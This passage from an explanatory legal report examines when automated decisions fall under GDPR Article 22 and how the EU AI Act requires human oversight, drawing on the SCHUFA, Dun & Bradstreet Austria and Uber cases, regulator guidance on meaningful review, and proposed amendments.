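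This reasoning changes the role of the bank's loan officer. If the bank's refusal is the decision, the bank can point to the officer as proof that it was not solely automated. But no person takes part in producing the score, so if the score is the decision, the officer's later actions matter only as evidence of how much it affects Anna. An officer who nearly always follows the score makes it more likely that Article 22 applies to the agency. A credit agency therefore cannot avoid the article by pointing to its customers' token reviewers, people who approve the machine's output without examining it.

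The CJEU's practical reason was that the alternative would leave a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency, which knows how it calculated the score, would not owe Anna the information that the GDPR requires for automated decisions. The bank might owe it to her but generally could not provide it, because the agency does not share its method. The judges also saw a risk that companies would get around Article 22 by splitting the work this way.

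The ruling is less clear about how strongly a lender must rely on a score. The CJEU also described the score as playing a "determining role", but it set no threshold. A commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out that a score is less obviously a decision than a refusal of credit is, and that the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how banks use scores to treat it as one. Different facts could lead to a different result. If one bank rejects everyone with a low score and another treats the score as one factor among ten, the same score would be a decision about Anna at the first bank but only information at the second, and the agency might not know which applies.

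The ruling also leaves open what happens when a bank calculates the score itself. The gap that worried the CJEU does not arise then, because one organisation calculates the score, refuses the loan and holds all the information. Anna would probably have to show that the bank's staff had no real part in refusing her.

The CJEU ruled only on credit agencies that score people's ability to pay. But its reasoning seems to extend to any firm that rates people for others, such as a company that ranks job applicants for employers who hardly look beyond the ranking.

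### A prohibition or a right to object

Because Article 22 is worded as a "right", lawyers disagreed about what happens if the person never invokes it, much as they had over Article 15 of the Directive. Some thought the bank could automate its decisions until Anna objected, while others thought it could not do so unless an exception applied, whether or not she objected.

There are good textual arguments for reading Article 22 as a right that people must invoke, rather than as a prohibition. It is in the same chapter as the rights of access and erasure, which people exercise by asking. The drafters also used explicit language for a prohibition in Article 9 of the GDPR, which states that the processing of data on matters such as health and religion "shall be prohibited".

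The structure of Article 22 suggests instead that the rule applies even if the person does not object. One of its exceptions is the person's explicit consent, which the bank would never need if Anna's silence were enough. People whose cases fall under an exception can also usually ask for a human to intervene. If the general rule gave them only that same right, it would differ little from its exceptions.

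In SCHUFA, the CJEU followed its Advocate General, who advises the judges before they rule, and held that Article 22 lays down a "prohibition in principle" that applies even if the individual does not invoke it. The judges did not go through the arguments for the other view, but theirs is the more sensible reading, because people who do not know that software rejected them cannot object. This reading also means that a data protection authority can treat an unlawful automated refusal as a breach without waiting for Anna to object.

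### The three exceptions

Lenders have a strong interest in finding an exception, because they use automated scoring to handle applications quickly and cheaply. The GDPR allows solely automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent.

The contract exception applies when the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and a controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. The word "necessary" is hard to interpret. Anna's bank must decide whether to lend to her, but that doesn't mean the decision must be automated. If automation is necessary only when no human could do the job, the exception would almost never apply, since bankers approved loans for centuries without computers. But counting automation as necessary whenever it is useful would extend the exception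 to nearly every business that operates online. The credit agency has a further problem because it has no contract with Anna, though it might argue that the text refers to a contract with "a data controller", which could be the bank.

The second exception applies when EU or national law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards. Recital 71 gives the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion as examples. This was the exception at issue in SCHUFA. The Wiesbaden court thought that only Paragraph 31 of Germany's data protection act could authorise the agency's scoring, and it doubted that this provision was valid, partly because it regulates the use of scores and not their production. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court but warned that if the provision was invalid, SCHUFA would automatically be in breach of the prohibition.

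The CJEU held that a national law authorising automated decisions under this exception must also respect the GDPR's general principles, such as fairness and accuracy. The law also may not set the outcome in advance for cases where a company's interests have to be weighed against an individual's.

Explicit consent is the third exception, although the Commission had rejected a consent exception in 1992. Consent must be freely given to be valid, which offers some protection, but the validity of Anna's consent would be doubtful if the bank offered no other way to apply.

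Even under an exception, an automated decision may use sensitive data, such as a person's health or ethnic origin, only if the person has explicitly consented to that use or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. Recital 71 adds that solely automated decisions should not concern children.

### A person before the decision or after it

When no exception applies, the bank must involve a person before it refuses Anna. Under the contract or consent exception, the bank can refuse her by computer alone and has to involve a person afterwards only if she asks. Article 22 then gives her at least the right to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. If the bank relies on a law instead, that law must provide the safeguards, and the CJEU read recital 71 as requiring at least the same ones.

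When the human gets involved makes a big difference to who benefits. A person who takes part before the decision is involved in every case, while one who intervenes on request sees only the cases of people who complain. To complain, Anna has to know that a computer refused her, know that she can ask for a human, and think it worth the trouble. People who do all this are unlikely to be typical of those the computer got wrong. A reviewer who disagrees with the computer must also reverse a decision their employer has already made, which may be harder than deciding a fresh case.

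Review on request does have advantages. A bank that gets only a few complaints can spend longer on each, and the reviewer hears Anna's side of the story, which an officer working through many applications may never hear. But the delay can harm her, and Article 22 does not adopt the Commission's 1992 suggestion that a bank wait for a human to study the file before refusing.

Anna's right is to human intervention "on the part of the controller". If the score is the decision, as it can be under SCHUFA, the controller is the credit agency. Someone there can correct a false entry and recalculate the score, but they cannot grant her the loan. Anna would have to reapply to the bank with the new score, unless the bank's refusal was itself a solely automated decision that she could challenge there.

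### What explanation Anna can demand

The right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who does not know the reasons for it. Yet Article 22 does not mention an explanation. Recital 71 does, but a recital cannot create a right by itself. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions but does not define "meaningful".

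Dun & Bradstreet Austria supplied much of the missing definition. The operator had refused the customer, CK, a phone contract after she failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked why, the credit company told her it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally, and it claimed trade secrecy for the rest. In October 2019 an Austrian federal court held that this was not enough. But the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that Dun & Bradstreet had met its obligation, even though the company had told CK nothing new.

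The company also seemed to have given CK false information. It had told her that her credit standing was very good, but in the actual profile she was rated as unable to pay €10 a month. When she challenged the city's decision, the Vienna administrative court appointed an expert to work out what information she would need. The expert's list included the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. So that she could check the company's answer, the expert also wanted a list of the scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

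In February 2025 the CJEU held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of the result it reached. The explanation must cover the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, so a general description of credit scoring is not enough. The court based this right on Article 15(1)(h), read together with recital 71. It reasoned that the information is mainly meant to let people use their rights under Article 22, and that people cannot properly give their view on an automated decision or contest it if they cannot understand the reasons for it.

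The judges did not think it was enough to give the person a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed account of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. They suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. The agency might tell Anna, for example, that she would have passed with one fewer missed payment. If her record wrongly lists a missed payment, she then knows what to dispute. But this kind of explanation does not reveal whether a factor should have counted at all. Anna could learn that her score would have been higher at another address without learning why her address matters.

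A company cannot refuse disclosure simply by invoking trade secrets. As Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* explains, the company gives the disputed material confidentially to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see.

Together with SCHUFA, the ruling lets Anna put her question to the agency, which has the answer. However, the clearest right to an explanation covers only people whose decisions fall under Article 22, which is a serious limitation. If a loan officer really considers her case, Anna may find it harder to learn how the score was calculated, even though it may have strongly influenced the officer. The French law of 1978 gave people a right to contest a computer's reasoning without this limit.

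### The Commission's proposed rewrite

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to change Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to simplify the EU's digital laws. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a working paper for the member states' negotiators, gives the proposed wording. The article would have allowed organisations to make automated decisions "only where" one of the same three exceptions applies, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to such decisions. The contract exception would have applied "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise", that is, by a person. People could still have requested the safeguards. The United Kingdom had passed a law to replace its own version of the article a few months before the Commission's proposal.

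The Commission said the change was meant to provide legal certainty, and supporters argued that it would prevent an overly strict reading of the article. They had a point about the contract exception, because the word "necessary" leaves it unclear whether a bank may automate small loans. Under the new wording, Anna's bank could have automated them without showing that its staff could not do the work, and Anna could still have asked for a human afterwards.

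EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, opposed the change. In *Beyond Simplification*, it argued that the proposal would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. It also warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality.

The objection about prohibition and permission is weaker than it sounds, because "allowed only if" and "forbidden unless" cover the same cases. The new wording would also have confirmed the CJEU's view that the rule applies without anyone having to object first. The change in wording might still have had some effect, since courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly and could be more generous with a permission.

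The change to the contract exception was much more important. The draft recital asked organisations to choose the less intrusive option when several automated solutions were equally effective. A bank would therefore have compared programs with each other, but not with a loan officer. Loans, jobs and insurance all involve contracts, so much of the private sector could have stopped involving a person before the decision and offered human intervention only on request. EDRi's warning that this intervention could become a formality is more speculative, but it is reasonable to worry about a safeguard that so many people would have to know about and ask for.

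The member states' governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, soon backed away from the proposal. The compromise text of 20 February 2026 deleted the new wording and its recital, leaving Article 22 unchanged, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). EDRi welcomed this and urged the governments not to reopen the matter. The Swedish business federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, objected to the Council's wider retreat on the GDPR. In *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* ("The Council backs away from simplifying GDPR rules"), it complained that the package had taken a step in completely the wrong direction.

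Parliament has been slower. In late June 2026 its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report, which largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members proposed many other changes, and the privacy group noyb analysed more than 1,000 of their amendments on the GDPR and online privacy for its *Ranking*.

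The governments agreed their formal negotiating position on 21 October, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* covers personal data, AI training, cookies and the reporting of security incidents, but does not mention Article 22. The omission suggests, but does not prove, that the governments have kept their February position. They cannot begin final negotiations with Parliament until it agrees its own position.

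Campaigners still considered the outcome open on 19 November, when a coalition urged EU legislators not to sacrifice people's rights for simplification. The French Human Rights League (LDH), one of the signatories, published the appeal as *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026). In early December 2026, Article 22 was still in force in its original wording.

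## When a person's involvement counts as real

An organisation can avoid Article 22 by involving a person in the decision, but the GDPR does not specify how much involvement is required. The usual test comes from guidelines that the EU's national data protection authorities jointly adopted in 2017 and revised in February 2018. The guidelines do not bind courts, but the same authorities investigate companies and impose fines, so companies have good reason to follow them. The United Kingdom and California have since written their own definitions into law.

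### The test in the guidelines

According to the guidelines, a controller cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies computer-generated profiles to people and has no actual influence on the results, the decisions are still solely automated. Oversight has to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and the person responsible for it must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. A computer may recommend an outcome, as long as a person reviews the recommendation and takes other factors into account before deciding.

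The Commission had taken a similar view in its 1992 notes but never put it into the Directive. Privacy International (2017), a campaign group, welcomed the rule on fabricated involvement while the guidelines were still a draft. It also asked the authorities to distinguish more clearly between a person who uses an automatic profile to decide on a loan and an algorithm that decides alone.

An inspector could break the test into five parts: whether the reviewer had access to the evidence, competence, authority and enough time, and whether they actually considered the case. The guidelines explicitly mention competence, authority and consideration. Access and time are implied, because reviewers cannot consider data they cannot see or have no time to read.

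Reviewers must have access to evidence that the software did not have. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), gives the example of a blank address field. Software might draw the wrong conclusion from the blank, while a person could find out that the address is confidential for someone's protection. The authority warned that a decision may still count as solely automated if reviewers cannot look beyond the software's data.

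More data does not always help. An algorithm may use thousands of data points, and a risk score of 0.5 means little without an explanation. The draft uses the USS Vincennes as its example of a bad screen, but the crew misjudged whether the airliner was climbing, not which way it was heading, as the draft says.

A competent reviewer knows the subject well enough to decide the case without the software and understands in general terms how the software reaches its results. In medicine, for instance, one person may not have both kinds of knowledge, so the Dutch authority suggested that a team could share the review.

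Reviewers who have permission to disagree with a system may still lack real authority. In another of the draft's examples, a manager receives an automatic alert about an underperforming employee and sees that it concerns the wrong person, but nobody has told the manager how to correct the system. Reviewers may also hold back from disagreeing if their employer punishes mistakes harshly.

The authority set no minimum time because how much time is reasonable depends on the decision. An inspector can still ask how many cases each reviewer handles and whether there is a quota. A reviewer with 400 cases in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, even without taking breaks.

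An organisation can arrange all this in advance and still end up with a reviewer who clicks "approve" without reading. It is therefore hardest to check whether someone actually considered the case. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the Dutch authority's final guidance, published in July 2025, still requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors, not just the algorithm's inputs.

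### Uber, Ola and the reviewers in Kraków

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide whether Uber's reviewers had played a real or only a token role in deactivating the accounts of four drivers whom Uber accused of fraud. The drivers lost significant income, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary. Three received messages that did not specify what they had done wrong, and Uber told all four that its decision was final.

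Uber argued that people had made these decisions. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, the company told the court that software flagged possible fraud and that two employees of a specialist risk team in Kraków, Poland, then examined each case under internal protocols. The district court had accepted this account in 2021.

The appeal court found that the reviews by Uber's employees were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation by Fountain Court, the chambers of a barrister who assisted the drivers. According to an account in the AI Incident Database that is sympathetic to the drivers, Uber had not made clear how qualified the employees were and had given the drivers no chance to be heard.

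Uber had two trained people following a protocol, which is more than many companies would offer. The court, however, wanted evidence that these employees were able to review a case as the protocol described and had done so. The lack of a hearing relates to the guidelines' demand that reviewers consider all the relevant data. A driver might have had an innocent explanation for a strange route, and reviewers who looked only at what the software had flagged would never have learned of it.

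The court decided the case on its facts, so the ruling does not establish that a company must always hear people before it decides. The guidelines do not require a hearing at that stage. It is unclear whether Uber would have won if it had documented its employees' qualifications but not spoken to the drivers.

The drivers also won two linked cases about access to information. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary of the Ola case, drivers for Ola, another ride-hailing company, wanted to know about a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and how Ola allocated trips. The parties argued over whether the decisions significantly affected drivers and whether Ola could rely on an exception. Human review did little to help Ola's case because the district court had already found in 2021, from Ola's own explanation, that the company docked drivers' earnings for supposedly invalid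 trips without any person taking part. The appeal court ordered Ola to explain how it used the scores and profiles.

In the other linked case, drivers asked Uber about its systems for matching them with passengers and setting fares. Trade secrecy did not excuse Uber from giving relevant explanations, and in October 2023 a court ruled that the company had failed to comply, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

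Uber's deactivations led to a much larger penalty in August 2026, when the Dutch authority fined the company €824,990,000. The case covered 2018 to 2022, as PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports. It began with a 2020 complaint by the French Human Rights League on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Uber's software had suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and had suspended or permanently removed others for low ratings. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that these counted as automated decisions because of a "complete absence of human intervention". Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reported that Uber would appeal and that it denied ever having automated permanent deactivations.

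The fine is a less useful guide than the 2023 ruling to how much review is enough, because the authority found no reviewer at all and so did not have to judge the quality of one. A class action may test the rule on decisions that software makes far more often. The foundation WIE International alleged in 2026 that Uber also breaches Article 22 when it automatically sets drivers' pay and allocates rides.

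### Quasi-automation

Ben Wagner, a technology policy researcher, named the token reviewer's situation "quasi-automation" in *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019). He defined it as including people as a basic rubber stamp in an otherwise completely automated decision process. His three cases were self-driving cars, border searches based on airline passenger data, and content moderation on social media. In a passage that the Dutch authority quoted, he wrote that moderators typically get a few seconds for each post, earn little and rarely have legal training. He suspected that companies employed them partly to suggest human agency where there was very little.

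Wagner's main complaint was that a rubber-stamped decision can escape the law, because rules on automated decisions stop applying once a person takes part, and rules on human decisions are written on the assumption that the person was in charge. The guidelines partly solve this by treating such decisions as automated, but only if someone discovers what the reviewer actually did.

Some people use the term more loosely, for any decision a person makes that is influenced by a computer's recommendation. That would include a doctor who reads a program's suggestion, orders another test and then agrees with it. The stricter definition is more useful for Article 22, where the issue is whether the person had any influence of their own.

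### When a machine filters cases first

Reuben Binns and Michael Veale pointed out in *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021) that many decisions have several stages, some automated and some human. A careful person at the last stage may never see the people whom a machine screened out earlier.

Suppose a company receives 1,000 job applications. Software rejects 900, and a recruiter reads the other 100 carefully and hires one person. If the decision is the choice of whom to hire, a competent human made it, but if each rejection is a decision, the company made 900 decisions with no human involvement. Binns and Veale argued that the text of Article 22 does not settle which of these counts as the decision.

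The filter ends the 900 rejected applicants' chance of the job, but for the 100 who pass, it only leads to a human reading their application. One can therefore argue that it made a significant decision about only the 900. If so, the company would not know which applicants Article 22 protected until the filter had finished running.

The best reading is that Article 22 protects the 900. Each of them lost a job opportunity without anyone looking at their application, and the recruiter's work on the other 100 did not affect their rejection. The guidelines support this reading. In their example, a popular employer with tens of thousands of applications may need a fully automated sift to draw up a shortlist. The authorities discussed this example under the contract exception, which the employer would not need if a recruiter's involvement at the end were enough to take the sift outside Article 22.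 An employer with only 1,000 applications would find it harder to show that automation was necessary.

In SCHUFA, the CJEU similarly looked past the lender's refusal to the score behind it. But a company could design its process to make the filter harder to see. If the software ranks all 1,000 applicants and rejects nobody, the recruiter can in theory open any application. A recruiter with time for only 100 will probably start at the top, and the other 900 applicants will be no better off than if the software had rejected them.

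Filters can also select people for closer attention. Tax authorities use software to choose which returns to check, so a human sees the cases that the software selects. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) advised that this needs no special legislation under certain conditions. According to the Dutch government's summary for the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house of parliament, officials may use the selection to decide whether to ask questions or collect information, but a human must be meaningfully involved before there are any consequences. The authorities must also check for discrimination beforehand.

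This distinction is sensible, although being selected can itself be a burden. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) addressed that in a letter of 8 August by adding the condition that selection must not automatically have other significant effects. According to the Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax administration, the regulator had also been concerned that real human involvement did not always follow a selection, or that the administration could not yet demonstrate that it did.

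### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists twelve assumptions about the technology, the people who supervise it and how the two interact, all of which the EDPS considers mistaken. One is that a decision is not automated if a human supervises it. The EDPS wanted organisations to treat a system as if it were operating by itself when reviewers rely heavily on its recommendations.

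Another assumption is that a system will hand a case over to a person when it is too difficult for the system. But a program that assesses benefit claims may process contradictory income records because nobody designed it to refer such claims to a person. The Supervisor also doubted that explanations necessarily help. They usually show how a program handles routine cases, and a simple explanation can make a wrong recommendation more convincing.

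Several of the assumptions concern working conditions. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined what help they got. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared tax records with the income people had reported to the benefits agency. Staff were supposed to check the resulting debt notices, but management set volume targets, and many employees passed the notices on without a proper review.

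The Supervisor uses Robodebt as an example of a reviewer without "fitting intentions". The requirement for such intentions comes from a 2024 paper by Sarah Sterz and colleagues, who thought effective oversight also required the power to intervene, access to information and the freedom to use one's judgement. Intention is not explicitly part of the Article 22 test, but it probably deserves more attention, because someone with enough time, knowledge and authority may still approve everything if their bonus depends on it.

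The Supervisor's proposals go well beyond telling reviewers to be careful:

- Reviewers could record their own judgement before they see the software's output, so that it cannot influence them.
- Two people could examine important cases, ideally without knowing each other's conclusions.
- Training could include cases in which the system failed, since exposure to failures can reduce automation bias.
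- Outside auditors could examine how reviewers behave as well as how the software performs.
- People affected by the decisions could report errors, and the organisation could use their reports to correct the system.

The paper also discusses "institutionalised distrust", an idea that Johann Laux adapted from democratic theory. An organisation would rotate supervisors, have several people share decisions and let outsiders challenge the results in court, rather than assume that supervisors are competent and well-meaning.

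These proposals are reasonable but expensive. An organisation that asks two people to judge every case independently before seeing the computer's answer loses most of the savings it bought the computer to achieve. The Supervisor accepted that lower risks may justify lighter checks, but also warned that human oversight cannot make up for a system that is unfit for use.

In the paper, which does not offer a legal interpretation, the Supervisor defined meaningful oversight as involvement that improves the quality of decisions. The guidelines do not require that improvement. Under them, a prejudiced loan officer who studies every file and makes worse decisions than the software would still count as involved. Article 22 can ensure that a person takes part, but other rules, such as those against discrimination, have to deal with poor decisions by that person.

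### What would prove a real review

The GDPR requires controllers to show that they comply with its principles. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*, argued that human involvement should be treated as part of this duty and not just as an individual right. They noted that the person affected does not see the reviewer and has no right to learn who reviewed the case or how. If the controller keeps no evidence of the review, nobody else is likely to have any. Under the guidelines, controllers should record how much humans are involved, and at what stage, in a data protection impact assessment, the risk study that the GDPR requires for risky processing.

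Such an assessment has the same weakness as Uber's protocols, because it describes what should happen rather than what did. A controller would do better to keep a record of each case as well. The record could show what the reviewer opened, what they concluded before seeing the output, which facts they considered that the software lacked, and why they agreed or disagreed. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends decision logs, a record of every override and a maximum workload for each shift. It is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, so completing it would not prove that a private company had complied with the law.

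None of these records is conclusive. A file can stay open while the reviewer does something else, and reviewers who must give reasons soon learn to paste the same sentence into every case. Detailed logs also put reviewers under surveillance. Still, a reason that mentions something specific to the applicant is hard to write without reading the application.

The override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change, does not by itself prove that their involvement is real, because it does not measure whether the changes are right. Suppose that software gets 20 of 1,000 cases wrong. A perfect reviewer corrects those 20 and has an override rate of 2%. A reviewer who changes 20 cases at random has the same rate, but on average corrects fewer than one error and makes more than 19 correct decisions wrong.

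A rate of zero can be more revealing if there are enough cases. If software makes mistakes in 1% of cases, there is about a 60% chance that a batch of 50 contains no mistakes, so a reviewer who changes nothing may have done the job properly. In a batch of 1,000, a reviewer who changes nothing has almost certainly missed at least one mistake. But the controller has to know the software's error rate to draw this conclusion, and it usually has only an estimate.

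A low override rate is therefore grounds for suspicion but not proof of token review. Auditors found that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. The Supervisor noted that this might reflect trust in the tool, but that it also raised doubts about whether officers were exercising independent judgement. A high rate is not very reassuring either because, according to the checklist, a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly should not be in use. A controller that treated the override rate as a target would encourage its staff to change correct decisions.

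Planted errors give better evidence of whether reviewers examine cases. Airports already use them, sometimes adding a fictional weapon to the X-ray image of a bag and then telling screeners whether they spotted it. A bank could insert invented loan applications with wrong outputs and measure how many its reviewers catch, and how often they change correct outputs. This would not put a real applicant at risk. But the invented errors might be easier to spot than real ones, and a good result would not prove that anyone had examined a particular person's application.

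Planted errors would also have to cover rejections. In the hiring example, a test using only the 100 shortlisted applications would reveal nothing about the 900 that the software rejected. The checklist suggests sampling decision logs, for instance 10% of them, and including both positive and negative outcomes. If the software had wrongly rejected 45 good applicants, a random sample of 90 rejections would contain four or five of them on average. The company would learn that its filter was faulty, but unless it reviewed the other 810 rejected applications, about 40 good applicants would stay rejected without anyone having read their applications.

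## Duties to build and staff human oversight in EU law

Article 22 gives people a right they can use against an organisation that leaves decisions about them to a computer. The EU's AI Act of 2024 mostly imposes duties on companies. Like older EU laws on lifts and toys, it treats AI as a product that must be safe before anyone sells it. The provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market, must design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer, which uses the system, must assign suitable people to oversee it. A rejected job applicant cannot use the Act to demand a human reviewer. But even if no applicant complains, authorities can fine a large company that neglects these duties up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

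This helps people who never learn that a computer rejected them, provided an authority investigates on their behalf. The duties cover only high-risk AI systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and border control. Annex I lists EU laws on products, such as medical devices, whose safety may depend on AI. The Commission estimated that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market would be high-risk, according to Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025). The duties do not apply yet. EU legislators postponed them in July 2026, and those for Annex III systems will now apply from December 2027.

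### What the provider must build

If a software company sells a supermarket chain a program that ranks job applicants, the software company is the provider and the chain is the deployer. According to *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026), such a program usually extracts facts from each CV and the job description and turns both into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It then scores how similar each CV is to the job description and ranks the applicants to produce a shortlist. A recruiter makes the final decision.

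Article 14(1) requires the software company to design its program so that people such as that recruiter can oversee it "effectively" while it is in use. A recruiter who sees only the final ranking can watch the program but has little chance of noticing a mistake. The 2026 amendments did not change the article's wording, which the European Commission's *Article 14* gives in full.

Under the second paragraph, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. So the software company cannot sell an inaccurate program on the grounds that recruiters will correct it. The company must also consider misuse that it can reasonably foresee. For example, it should expect some recruiters to read only the top 20 applications, even if its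 instructions say to look at every one.

Under the third paragraph, the amount of oversight depends on the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the program when technically feasible, such as displaying the original CV next to the score. It can also identify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as having a second recruiter check a sample of rejections. The provider may choose either kind or both, which gives it some reason to write instructions instead of improving its software, since the customer pays for the extra staff.

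The fourth paragraph lists what the program must enable an overseer to do:

- Understand what the program can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies. A recruiter might need to know that it misreads CVs with unusual layouts.
- Remain aware of automation bias.
- Interpret the output correctly. A score of 0.82 may measure how closely a CV resembles the job description, which is different from an 82% chance that the applicant would do the job well.
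- Decide not to use the program in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Intervene, or stop the program with a button or something similar so that it halts "in a safe state". For hiring software, this presumably means that unprocessed applications wait for a person and do not count as rejected.

The provider has to enable these five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". This is sensible for a law that covers both surgical robots and CV software, but it also lets providers argue that their product doesn't need one of the five. The paragraph requires the provider to give recruiters these abilities, but Article 14 doesn't require recruiters to check any particular number of applications.

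### What the employer must do

The supermarket chain's duties are in Article 26. The chain must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). The data protection authorities' test for meaningful human involvement also includes competence and authority, but it requires the reviewer to consider the relevant data in each case, which Article 26 does not. Article 26 does not mention time either, although one could argue that a recruiter with 72 seconds for each application lacks the necessary support.

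The Act divides the main work on the hiring tool as follows:

| Party | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Supplier of an AI model inside the program | Agree in writing with the software company on the information and technical access it needs |
| Software company (provider) | Manage risks, check the quality of the data, write documentation and instructions, build in logging, enable human oversight, and make the program accurate and secure |
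| Supermarket chain (deployer) | Follow the instructions, assign overseers, check the input data it controls, monitor the program, suspend it and report if it presents a risk, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is in use |
| Recruiter (overseer) | None under the Act |

The table includes the model's supplier because many software companies build on someone else's general-purpose AI model. The software company is responsible for the finished program, but it may not know enough about the model to show that the program complies. Punzi and colleagues, who worked with a bank's software and compliance teams, found that such information gaps can spread. If the software company cannot explain why the program prefers one CV to another, the chain's recruiters will struggle to oversee it. Under the 2026 amendments, the duty to make a written agreement now explicitly covers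 suppliers of AI models, and breaching that duty is now punishable by a fine.

A recruiter can avoid part of this problem by reading the CV itself. If the program's summary omits three years of work experience because the applicant listed them in a sidebar, a recruiter who reads only the summary will not see them.

The chain remains free to organise its own staff, so it can decide how many recruiters to assign and how many applications each must handle. This is probably unavoidable, since a law that covers hospitals, banks and supermarkets can hardly set one workload for all of them. But the chain also has an interest in assigning few recruiters, and the provider, which knows the program's weaknesses best, has no power over staffing.

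Although the applicants cannot demand a human, the chain must tell them that it uses the program, even if the program only assists a recruiter. Article 86 also lets them ask the chain to explain the program's role in a decision that significantly affects them. This right does not depend on Article 22, unlike the right to an explanation that the CJEU recognised in Dun & Bradstreet Austria, so an applicant could use it even if a recruiter really considered their case.

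### A person who can intervene

A recruiter overseeing a hiring program could be in the loop, meaning no rejection takes effect until they approve it, or on the loop, meaning the program sends rejections by itself unless they stop it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the first recruiter to a gate and the second to a switch.

Article 14 generally requires only that a person be able to intervene in a system or stop it. One reason is the range of systems it covers. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car that brakes in an emergency. Nobody could approve the braking in time, though a person could set the brakes' sensitivity beforehand. A rule that a person must take each decision would make such a system useless or illegal. The expert group that wrote the 2019 ethics guidelines had recognised this problem.

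Article 22 is narrower because it covers only decisions that significantly affect a person. Unless an exception applies, someone must take a real part in each of those decisions. The two rules can therefore lead to different results for the same program. Suppose the supermarket chain lets its program automatically reject 900 of 1,000 applicants while a well-trained recruiter monitors the results and can halt the process. This might satisfy Article 14, but each rejection would still be a solely automated decision under Article 22. If instead a recruiter carefully reads all 1,000 applications but the program's scores are impossible to interpret, Article 22 probably does not apply, but the software company may have breached Article 14.

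Laux and Ruschemeier reach a similar conclusion from the SCHUFA judgment. They argue that an organisation can comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still make automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, because the CJEU considered how much the score determined the final outcome as well as who was formally responsible for it. The AI Act leaves the GDPR's rules in place, so the decision chain has to comply with both.

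A gate does not always protect people better than a switch. As Baum and Laux point out, a recruiter who must approve every rejection is a gate even if they approve all of them without reading. A colleague who monitors the program and halts it after noticing that it has misread a batch of CVs may do more good. The timing of the monitoring also matters, because a weekly check of the logs can improve next week's rankings but comes too late to prevent this week's rejections.

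The same recruiter may both decide on individual applications and monitor the program as a whole. Baum and Laux treat this as a problem that the organisation has to design around. A recruiter who has followed the program's rankings all week is badly placed to notice that they were wrong.

### Two people for a face match

Article 14 does require human confirmation before action for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If a stadium could lawfully use such a system to look for banned supporters, a steward could not turn a spectator away because of a match until two such people had confirmed it.

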